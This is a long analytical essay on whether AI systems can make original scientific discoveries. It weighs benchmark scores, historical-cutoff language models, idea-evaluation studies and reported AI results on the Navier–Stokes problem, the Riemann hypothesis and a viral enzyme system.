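The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. One published example is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

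The organisers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed on it, which partly explains why the first scores were below 10%. In February 2025 OpenAI reported 26.6% for Deep Research, a system that could search the web. In November Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with several hundred unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. The answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check and that are hard to guess. At first, models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder tier of 50 research-level problems, on which the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier with 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that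 no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Epoch's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Wolf wants models to doubt accepted answers, but when the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one loses a point.

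Both men can explain the rise in scores. Amodei expects models to improve at nearly everything that takes intelligence, which surely includes problems that occupy specialists for days. Wolf sees these exams as work for a good student, so he would expect models to pass them eventually. Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. If a rise like this had a 90% probability under Amodei's view and 80% under Wolf's, someone who began undecided would now favour Amodei's by only 53% to 47%. Amodei took more of a risk, however, because scores that stayed at 5% would have counted heavily against his view and hardly at all against Wolf's.

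Unsolved problems test the ability to do original research better than exams do, because no examiner already has the answer. Models have begun to solve some of these problems too.

### Wolf's four criteria for a better test

Wolf would rather test whether a model can do four things:

- challenge what it learned in training
- take bold counterfactual approaches
- make general proposals from tiny hints
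- ask non-obvious questions that lead to new research.

This is a fair description of a great scientist, but much of it also describes a crank. Both tests and training therefore need to include cases in which the textbooks are right.

A small mismatch between theory and measurement can lead to a discovery or come from faulty equipment. Kepler gave up circular orbits partly because his best theory with circles missed Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. In 2011, physicists in Italy detected neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, but the cause was mainly a loose cable.

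The orbits of Uranus and Mercury would make a good pair of questions for testing whether a model can tell when to keep a theory and when to doubt it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers were right to trust Newton's theory and look for another planet, and they found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet again, but this time Newton's theory was at fault.

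The imaginary worlds created by Zhang and by Yang and colleagues already test the first two criteria to some extent. But a model in these worlds can discover only what a person has already thought of, and Wolf makes the same complaint about exams.

### Models that know only old texts

In a postscript, Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a historical version of the test, training a model only on what people knew by about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

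Using history helps because the judges know what a good answer looks like. They could also check a new theory against numbers in the old texts. For example, astronomers knew before general relativity that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity gives that figure from the sun's mass and the size and shape of the orbit, without any parameters adjusted to fit.

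The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. A model trained on those papers would only have to finish answering a question Einstein had already posed. With a cutoff of 1900, a model would also have to come up with the question.

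*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting a modern model to write as if it were in the past produces convincing historical text. Telling such a model to pretend that it is 1911 would be the cheapest method, but the prompt could hardly remove what the model learned about relativity from thousands of texts. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old texts. The same paper describes GPT-1914, a small model trained this way on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training it might have cost only $1,440 at commercial prices, but its writing is less fluent and coherent than real writing of the time.

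Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built a larger historical language model, TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They compared it with other historical models and two modern ones on multiple-choice science questions from American schools. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Dates of the texts | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
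| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

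Most of the historical models did about as well as guessing on the harder questions. Luo and colleagues point out that modern questions may be somewhat unfair to them, but a model that has trouble with school science is unlikely to work out general relativity. If one of these models failed Hassabis's test, nobody would learn much about whether a stronger model could be original.

The main problem is probably a shortage of training text, especially relevant text. TypewriterLM was trained on about two and a half passes through a collection of 54 billion tokens, while Qwen3-4B, which has fewer parameters, was trained on some 36 trillion tokens. TypewriterLM's collection is in English, but many of the papers that Einstein relied on were in German or French. The scientific papers in the collection, which come from the Royal Society, make up only 0.13% of the total. Some of the books also cover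 science, but most of the text has nothing to do with physics.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training text, because scanned books often contain library stamps, catalogue entries and notes added long after publication. According to Luo and colleagues, Talkie-1930 can name the American president in 1936, six years after its cutoff. Leaks can also come from the second stage of training, because developers often use answers written by modern people or models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", appeared in an old source passage.

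They then checked for leaks by measuring how much 2,344 historical events surprised each model. They took the probability p that a model gave to the description and date of an event and calculated

surprise = −log₂(p) / (length of the text in bytes)

A historical model assigned lower probability to events after its cutoff than to earlier ones, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly level across the centuries. This suggests that the historical model's training data contained little about later wars and elections, but a test of physics needs a much cleaner collection. If one in a million of the collection's 54 billion tokens came from after 1913, it would include 54,000 modern tokens, enough for a short book on relativity.

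Even with a perfectly clean model, the person who writes the prompt can reveal the answer. Suppose physicists in 1905 had 1,000 assumptions they might have dropped. Picking the one to drop takes about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A prompt that mentions clocks and distant events might narrow the choice to two, which would supply about nine of those bits. The testers could partly correct for this by writing equally detailed prompts about assumptions that turned out to be right, and counting how often the model rejects those too.

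Wolf's version uses a recent discovery, which avoids the shortage of text because the model can be of any size and trained on modern text. Zonglin Yang and colleagues had already tried something similar in *MOOSE-Chem* (2024). They collected 51 chemistry papers from 2024 and used a model whose training data ended in October 2023. They gave the model each paper's background and research question, along with other papers that included the ones the discovery drew on. In many cases, the model came close to the chemists' main idea.

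This is good evidence that a model can make a new connection between known facts, but Yang and colleagues had supplied the question, and Wolf considers coming up with the question the hard part. Such tests also go out of date quickly, because scientists discuss their discoveries and post drafts online before they publish, and the next model's training data will probably include that material.

### Scoring questions instead of answers

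A few researchers have tried to score ideas directly. Kai Ruan and colleagues developed LiveIdeaBench, in which a model must propose an idea from a single scientific keyword, which comes close to Wolf's criterion about tiny hints. Other models then rate the idea for qualities such as originality and feasibility. Ruan and colleagues compared more than 40 models and found that scores on general benchmarks did not predict LiveIdeaBench scores well.

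Wolf would expect this result, and unlike the studies of schoolchildren, it concerns models themselves. But nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out. Models judged them instead, and if those judgments were unreliable, the scores would have matched other benchmarks poorly even if originality and exam ability go together.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto used human judges instead. In their 2024 study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a model or a person. Other researchers then reviewed the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

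A benchmark that relied on experts' first impressions would therefore have overrated the model's ideas. Carrying out the ideas is a better way to judge them, but at 100 hours each, 1,000 ideas would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more than 1,000 scored attempts, so it would also be hard for developers to find a way to reward good questions, as Wolf hopes they will. In computer science, though not in biology, models could carry out many of the projects themselves, which might make the scoring practical.

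## What AI systems have discovered so far

A discovery is better evidence of originality than any score for promising ideas. In March 2025, Wolf wrote that models had "all of humanity's knowledge in memory" yet had never produced new knowledge by connecting facts that nobody had connected before. Since then, AI systems have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and suggested a few ideas in biology that people later tested in the laboratory. But people posed nearly all of the questions, and some of the results are disputed.

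### The puzzle of the missing connections

Patel had asked Amodei almost the same question in an interview in August 2023. He wanted to know why models that had memorized practically everything people had written hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two facts about a symptom together pointed to a cure.

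Amodei thought AI models showed an ordinary kind of creativity, but agreed that they had made no big scientific discoveries. His main explanation was that they weren't skilled enough yet, though he thought they were close to being able to combine what they knew. He expected biology to suit them because it rewards broad knowledge more than physics does. He admitted that he wasn't sure why their enormous memory hadn't already given them an advantage.

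The blogger Scott Alexander gave Patel a simpler answer in 2025, that people don't do this either, since nobody automatically sees everything that follows from what they know. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and comparing them at one pair a second would take nearly 16,000 years. Don Swanson found his link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome because he went looking for links of that kind, and by 2023 hardly anyone had asked a model to do that.

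The pseudonymous essayist Gwern attributes language models' lack of breakthroughs to the way developers run them. In "LLM Daydreaming" (2025), he points out that a model stops learning when its training ends and does nothing between requests, whereas people often have ideas while their minds wander. He proposes a loop in which a program keeps picking two concepts at random. One model looks for a non-obvious link between them, another judges the link, and the program adds good links to its memory for later rounds. Most pairs would produce nothing useful, so most of the computing would look wasted. Gwern suggests that companies might pay for it anyway and use the results to train cheaper models.

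The software engineer Sean Goedecke had already been trying to build something similar. He found that simply giving a model two ideas and asking for connections worked badly with the models he tried, including o3 and GPT-4.1. In another post, he considered whether models lacked ideas because they couldn't do physical experiments, but objected that this wouldn't explain their lack of progress in mathematics. That was a good objection at the time, but models have since made much more progress in mathematics than in biology, so the lack of experiments may matter after all.

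### Retrieval and manifold filling

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a more pessimistic explanation in a podcast interview in March 2025. He said that AI would make discoveries one day but that language models would not. In his view, they mostly retrieve. A model trained on enough text can answer nearly any question a reasonable person would ask, but only because it has seen the answer or something close to it. Inventing a solution to a new problem requires a mental model of how things work and a search through the likely results of different actions, and he doesn't think predicting words provides either. LeCun has since founded a company to build a different kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in this argument too.

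An episode in October 2025 seemed to support Wolf. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had done the useful work of finding solutions that other people had already published.

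Yet a language model had done more than retrieve as early as 2023, when Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which worked on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496. FunSearch had a model write a huge number of short programs for building cap sets, scored each program automatically, and gave the best ones back to the model as examples. One of the programs built a cap set of 512 points. By the four grades of novelty, this was a new answer to a set question. It didn't connect unrelated facts, so it doesn't refute Wolf's exact claim, but the model couldn't have retrieved the answer, because no text contained it.

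Wolf's own phrase for what models do, "manifold filling", is harder to test. If it literally means filling the gaps between known points, it is almost certainly wrong, as Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun himself showed in 2021. Suppose a training set consists of points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to lie between the old ones, inside the smallest convex shape that contains them all, only if there are more than roughly

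2^(d/2) / d

of them. With 100 dimensions that is already about 11 trillion points, and models represent text with thousands of dimensions. In this sense nearly everything a model writes lies outside its training data, including its nonsense.

Wolf must therefore mean something looser, perhaps that an expert could have reached the result by varying or combining familiar ideas. Some of the early successes fit that description. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, solved an Erdős problem more or less on their own. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that nobody seemed to have published the result before, but that others had proved similar results by similar methods.

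### Google's co-scientist and the bacterial tails

The best-known candidate for a new connection came from Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, about two weeks before Wolf's essay. In this system, copies of Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, biologists at Imperial College London, tried it on a question they had already answered in unpublished work.

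Penadés and Costa study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. The pieces make their own protein shells but need a virus's tail to get into a cell. The researchers wanted to know how the same pieces had reached very different species of bacteria. After years of work, they had found that the pieces take tails from several kinds of virus, and that different tails let them enter different species. The co-scientist proposed five explanations in two days and ranked this one first.

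New Scientist then reported that the system had been given the group's own 2023 paper, which mentions the theft of viral tails in its title. Penadés said that all the parts of the idea had been published, but in separate places, and that the system had put them together. The only step missing from the 2023 paper was that the pieces use tails from more than one kind of virus. The system therefore made a small new connection between known facts, in answer to a question the biologists supplied. Comparing its two days with their several years is also unfair to the biologists, because they spent much of that time on experiments to show that the idea was true.

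Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver scarring, and it proposed three types of drug that affect how cells read their DNA. In tests on small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue, two of the three types reduced scarring, while drugs aimed at two targets that Peltz had chosen himself did not. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved as a cancer treatment. Critics objected that researchers had long known such drugs to work against scarring. If so, the co-scientist had mainly chosen well from the existing literature, though on this small sample it chose better than Peltz did.

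The drug rentosertib has got further than any of these. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks that protein. In a trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Insilico's software also differs a lot from the general-purpose models that Wolf was criticizing. Doctors had wanted such a drug for decades, so this too is a new answer to an existing question. It fits Amodei's view fairly well, including his expectation of delays, since the work took about six years to reach a modest trial even with a quick start.

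### Conjectures that most mathematicians believed

Mathematics has produced the clearest results, partly because people can check them without an experiment. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof.

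The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A single map with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture. Such a map is extremely hard to find but fairly easy to check with algebra software.

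Like Move 37, the result went against expert opinion but answered a question that had already been posed. Mathematicians had generally expected the conjecture to be true, but everybody who works on a conjecture knows that it is unproven and may be false. Disproving it therefore did not overturn an accepted assumption, which would be the highest grade of novelty.

In October OpenAI announced something similar in computer science, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Many researchers expected it to be true and had built other results on it. That brings it closer to an accepted assumption, though they too had stated it as a hypothesis. Experts still have to work through OpenAI's argument.

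### The Navier–Stokes equations

The most contested case is OpenAI's solution to a problem about fluids. For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity, and f is any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a prize of $1 million each. It asked for a proof that a smooth flow always stays smooth, or an example of one that breaks down. The example may include an outside force, as long as the force is smooth.

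The problem is hard even when a force is allowed. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the first equation and work out the f that would produce it, but f will normally become infinite too, which the rules don't allow. A solution needs a flow in which the other terms grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's solution, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. If that region halves its width in every direction, its volume falls to an eighth, so the fluid in it can move about 2.8 times as fast with no increase in energy.

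On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. They also assigned some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. About 100 agents answered that question in some 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer roughly 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version in Lean that a computer could check.

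This is a new answer to a question that people had posed as precisely as they could. The agents did the mathematics, but people chose what to work on, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and redirected the work to it. The rumour probably helped too, because it made a solution look possible.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged the proof, if it survives further scrutiny, by far the most important that an AI model had found. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on a related problem and had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force. They had built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began, according to Computational Complexity's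 *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work.

Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all allegations about where its proof came from. OpenAI maintains that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Outsiders can't determine whether it did without the training data. Even if the model did benefit, the pair hadn't solved the Navier–Stokes problem at that point, so there was no complete answer for it to copy.

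Another problem emerged in October, when a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof.

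On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper, also written with AI assistance, in which they claim that a breakdown can happen with no outside force pushing the fluid. That would be a more striking result. As of November 25, nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof, and the pair had not released a numerical certificate it depends on.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

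On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that they contain 372 groups of results, that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered one problem, the model produced results on roughly one in eleven. The successes would look like much stronger evidence if the failures were not counted.

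Nearly all the results apparently came from one agent answering one prompt. If so, human steering explains much less of them than it does in the Navier–Stokes case. But OpenAI didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its advisers had recommended doing so. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about how the model got its answers rather than whether they are correct. Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions.

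The release included progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But Kontorovich was talking about how hard the result was, while Wolf had in mind medals for connecting separate fields.

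On October 26, along with the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI announced a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle around. It also said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, "exists" in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. The proof can't be counted as a discovery until other people can read it.

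### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's model Claude had meanwhile made some progress on the Riemann hypothesis by accident. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians can extend to nearly all complex numbers. Apart from some zeros at the negative even numbers, all its zeros should lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. If they do, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For instance, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

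In August 2026, somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The bound apparently concerns the share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the request, and says Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude showed modest initiative in picking out the result as worth reporting, although mathematicians had been improving this sort of bound since the 1940s. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

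On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they worked on it for about six weeks, and the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps he doesn't yet fully follow.

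The next day, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. Lean checks only that the code proves the statement entered, so they also confirmed that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported on November 25 that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement, but it seems to have overlooked the certification. By early December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge its prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

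The proof is another new answer to an old question, one that was 167 years old. It may also make a new connection. Early readers say one of its core ideas is to carry methods from the Weil conjectures, which are about equations in finite number systems, over to the ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians had hoped to make this connection since the middle of the 20th century, because André Weil had proved something very like the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems, but nobody had made it work.

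As this case shows, the phrase "manifold filling" explains little. The proof does lie between things people already knew. But if filling that gap took 167 years and nearly every great number theorist failed to do it, then filling gaps includes some of the hardest and most valuable work in mathematics.

Mathematicians don't yet have an explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that people had really wanted an explanation. Alpöge admits that his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

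More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems with AI threatened the purpose of mathematics. Their complaint is close to Wolf's concern that AI can produce answers without asking new questions. A human who proves a great theorem usually understands it well enough to see what to ask next, and can teach others to do the same. If the proof is 17 million lines long and nobody understands it, somebody still has to make sense of it, work out what to ask next and teach others.

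### An enzyme system in viruses

The case closest to Amodei's forecast is in biology. In the spring of 2026, his company, Anthropic, set up a laboratory to look for new molecular systems in DNA databases. It announced the first result that September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that nobody had studied in detail. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 of these enzymes. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems down to 20 and wrote a report on each of the 20. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for such an enzyme sits near a row of short, evenly spaced DNA repeats and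 a gene for an unknown protein, a layout that resembles CRISPR. Biologists had seen the enzyme before, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the extra protein as part of one system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Human scientists then made the system in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. Anthropic named the system ART and thinks it might be programmable, like CRISPR, but doesn't know what it does, so the headline about a gene-editing tool is premature. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released, and Amodei called the finding preliminary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the paper.

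A few days later, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen named Mestre disputed the credit. The Irish Times reprinted the New York Times report on this under the headline *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*, a Turkish summary of the same report, his team had worked on these enzymes and related molecules for four years without publishing the results. The team had regularly used Claude in its research for the past three years and had given it important findings about them. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or had partly followed his team's work.

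Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't trained on what users typed, and that Anthropic's biologists had no access to those records. If this is correct, Claude found the system independently. Mestre offered no proof that it didn't, and outsiders can't check.

Whoever is right about the training data, the Copenhagen team's work affects how much Claude sped up the discovery. If people had already found the system and were preparing to publish, Claude sped it up by months, or perhaps a year or two. Amodei has also said that a team at Stanford independently described a similar but distinct system. Several people often make a discovery at about the same time once the databases are large enough, and this looks like such a case.

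ART is at about the stage CRISPR had reached in the Japanese papers of the 1980s, which described strange repeats of unknown function. Claude searched much faster than those researchers could have. It also had to judge which of 3,500 oddities deserved attention, because its only instruction was to look for something interesting. That judgment matters for Wolf's argument because it is a small version of Francisco Mojica's decision that his repeats were worth studying, and it comes nearest of all these cases to asking a new question. Even a perfectly obedient model can do this if somebody asks. But Claude chose 20 candidates, and people then had to decide which of them deserved months of laboratory work. Whether Claude chose well depends on what ART turns out to do.

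### Research without a clear test of success

Most of these successes came with some way to tell a good result from a bad one, such as a Lean check or a laboratory experiment. Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

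Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else works on their question. The result still fits the rest of the evidence. The agents had the question and could write the code, so they presumably lacked judgement about which experiments would convince an expert and what the results meant. Both models are also older than those behind the autumn's mathematical results, and nobody has published the same test with the newer ones.

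### Whether anything could prove Wolf wrong

Wolf anticipated some of this in his postscript, where he predicted that AI would produce elegant proofs and said that they wouldn't count. But someone who rules out the most likely successes in advance can be right whatever happens, so it matters which results would prove Wolf wrong.

His statement that models hadn't connected unrelated facts was easy to test. It may have been true in early 2025, the period it described, if the co-scientist's explanation of the bacterial tails was too small a step to count. It would be hard to defend for late 2026, although the best examples are connections that people had hoped for or partly made themselves.

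Wolf's prediction that models won't bring scientific revolutions is harder to test because it applies only until developers find a way to reward models for questioning what they know. OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model behind its autumn results. If such a model did start a revolution, Wolf could reply that its training must have changed in the way he asked for. To rule out that reply, he would have to say beforehand which changes in training would count as a break with current trends.

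The evidence is also lopsided, through no fault of Wolf's, because the discoveries that people can confirm quickly are mostly of the kind he excludes. A result that people can verify within days nearly always answers a question that somebody had already stated precisely, because otherwise there would be nothing to verify it against. People need much longer to recognize the value of a new question, about twenty years in Mojica's case. If a model had asked a brilliant new question in 2025, probably nobody would know it yet.

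Wolf's concession has turned out to be the least accurate part of his forecast. He expected elegance, but the Riemann proof is very inelegant. It also solved a much more important problem than his postscript suggested. If he thought of models as good students, he underestimated how far a good student could get on a hard question.

The Riemann proof could still meet Wolf's standard for mathematics, which is a connection that founds a new area of research, if mathematicians manage to extract its ideas and build on them. Even then, Wolf could correctly point out that people had suggested the connection decades earlier and that Alpöge chose the approach.

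## Whether many copies and many ideas can replace rare insight

Wolf may be right that a model hardly ever has an original idea, but Amodei expects millions of copies to run at once. If each copy has a small chance of an original idea, together they will have many, and people only need to find the good ones. This is a strong reply because it is compatible with nearly everything Wolf says about a single model. Whether it works depends on how much the ideas differ, how well somebody can sort them, and how much effort that takes.

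### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose one idea in 100,000 is a breakthrough and the copies generate a million ideas, which would include ten breakthroughs on average. Testing every idea would take 100,000 tests per breakthrough, so a person or another model filters them first. If the filter keeps 90% of the breakthroughs and 1% of the other ideas, nine breakthroughs and about 10,000 other ideas remain, and researchers would need about 1,112 tests per breakthrough. If the filter kept only 0.1% of the other ideas, they would need about 112.

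More generally, if a fraction p of the ideas are good, and the filter keeps a fraction t of the good ones and f of the bad ones, then

tests per success = 1 + f(1 − p)/(tp)

This formula doesn't include the total number of ideas. More copies produce more breakthroughs, but only better ideas or a better filter can reduce the number of tests each breakthrough takes.

Many copies can make up for the good ideas that a strict filter discards. A filter that kept only 45% of the good ideas but let through just 0.1% of the bad ones would require about 223 tests per success, a fifth as many as the first filter. The copies could replace the lost good ideas by generating twice as many ideas.

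The reply to Wolf depends heavily on p, and nobody knows its real value. If only one idea in a billion were a breakthrough, the first filter would leave about 11 million ideas to test for each success.

### Cheap and expensive tests

How long 1,112 tests would take depends on the field. If a computer took a minute to check each proof, it would finish in under 19 hours. But if each test were a six-month experiment on mice, and laboratories could run 100 at a time, the tests would take about six years. The better filter would cut that to about one year.

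Experiments can also give the wrong answer. If each one had a 5% chance of making a bad idea look good, then 10,000 bad ideas would produce about 500 false successes, compared with at most nine real ones. A second round of experiments would leave about 25 false successes and a third about one, but each round would take another six months. Checking formal proofs by computer doesn't produce false successes like these.

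*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how cheap it has become to try open mathematical problems with AI. It tests AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. One attempt at the whole set costs at most $20,400, and a current system solved problems of real mathematical interest by itself.

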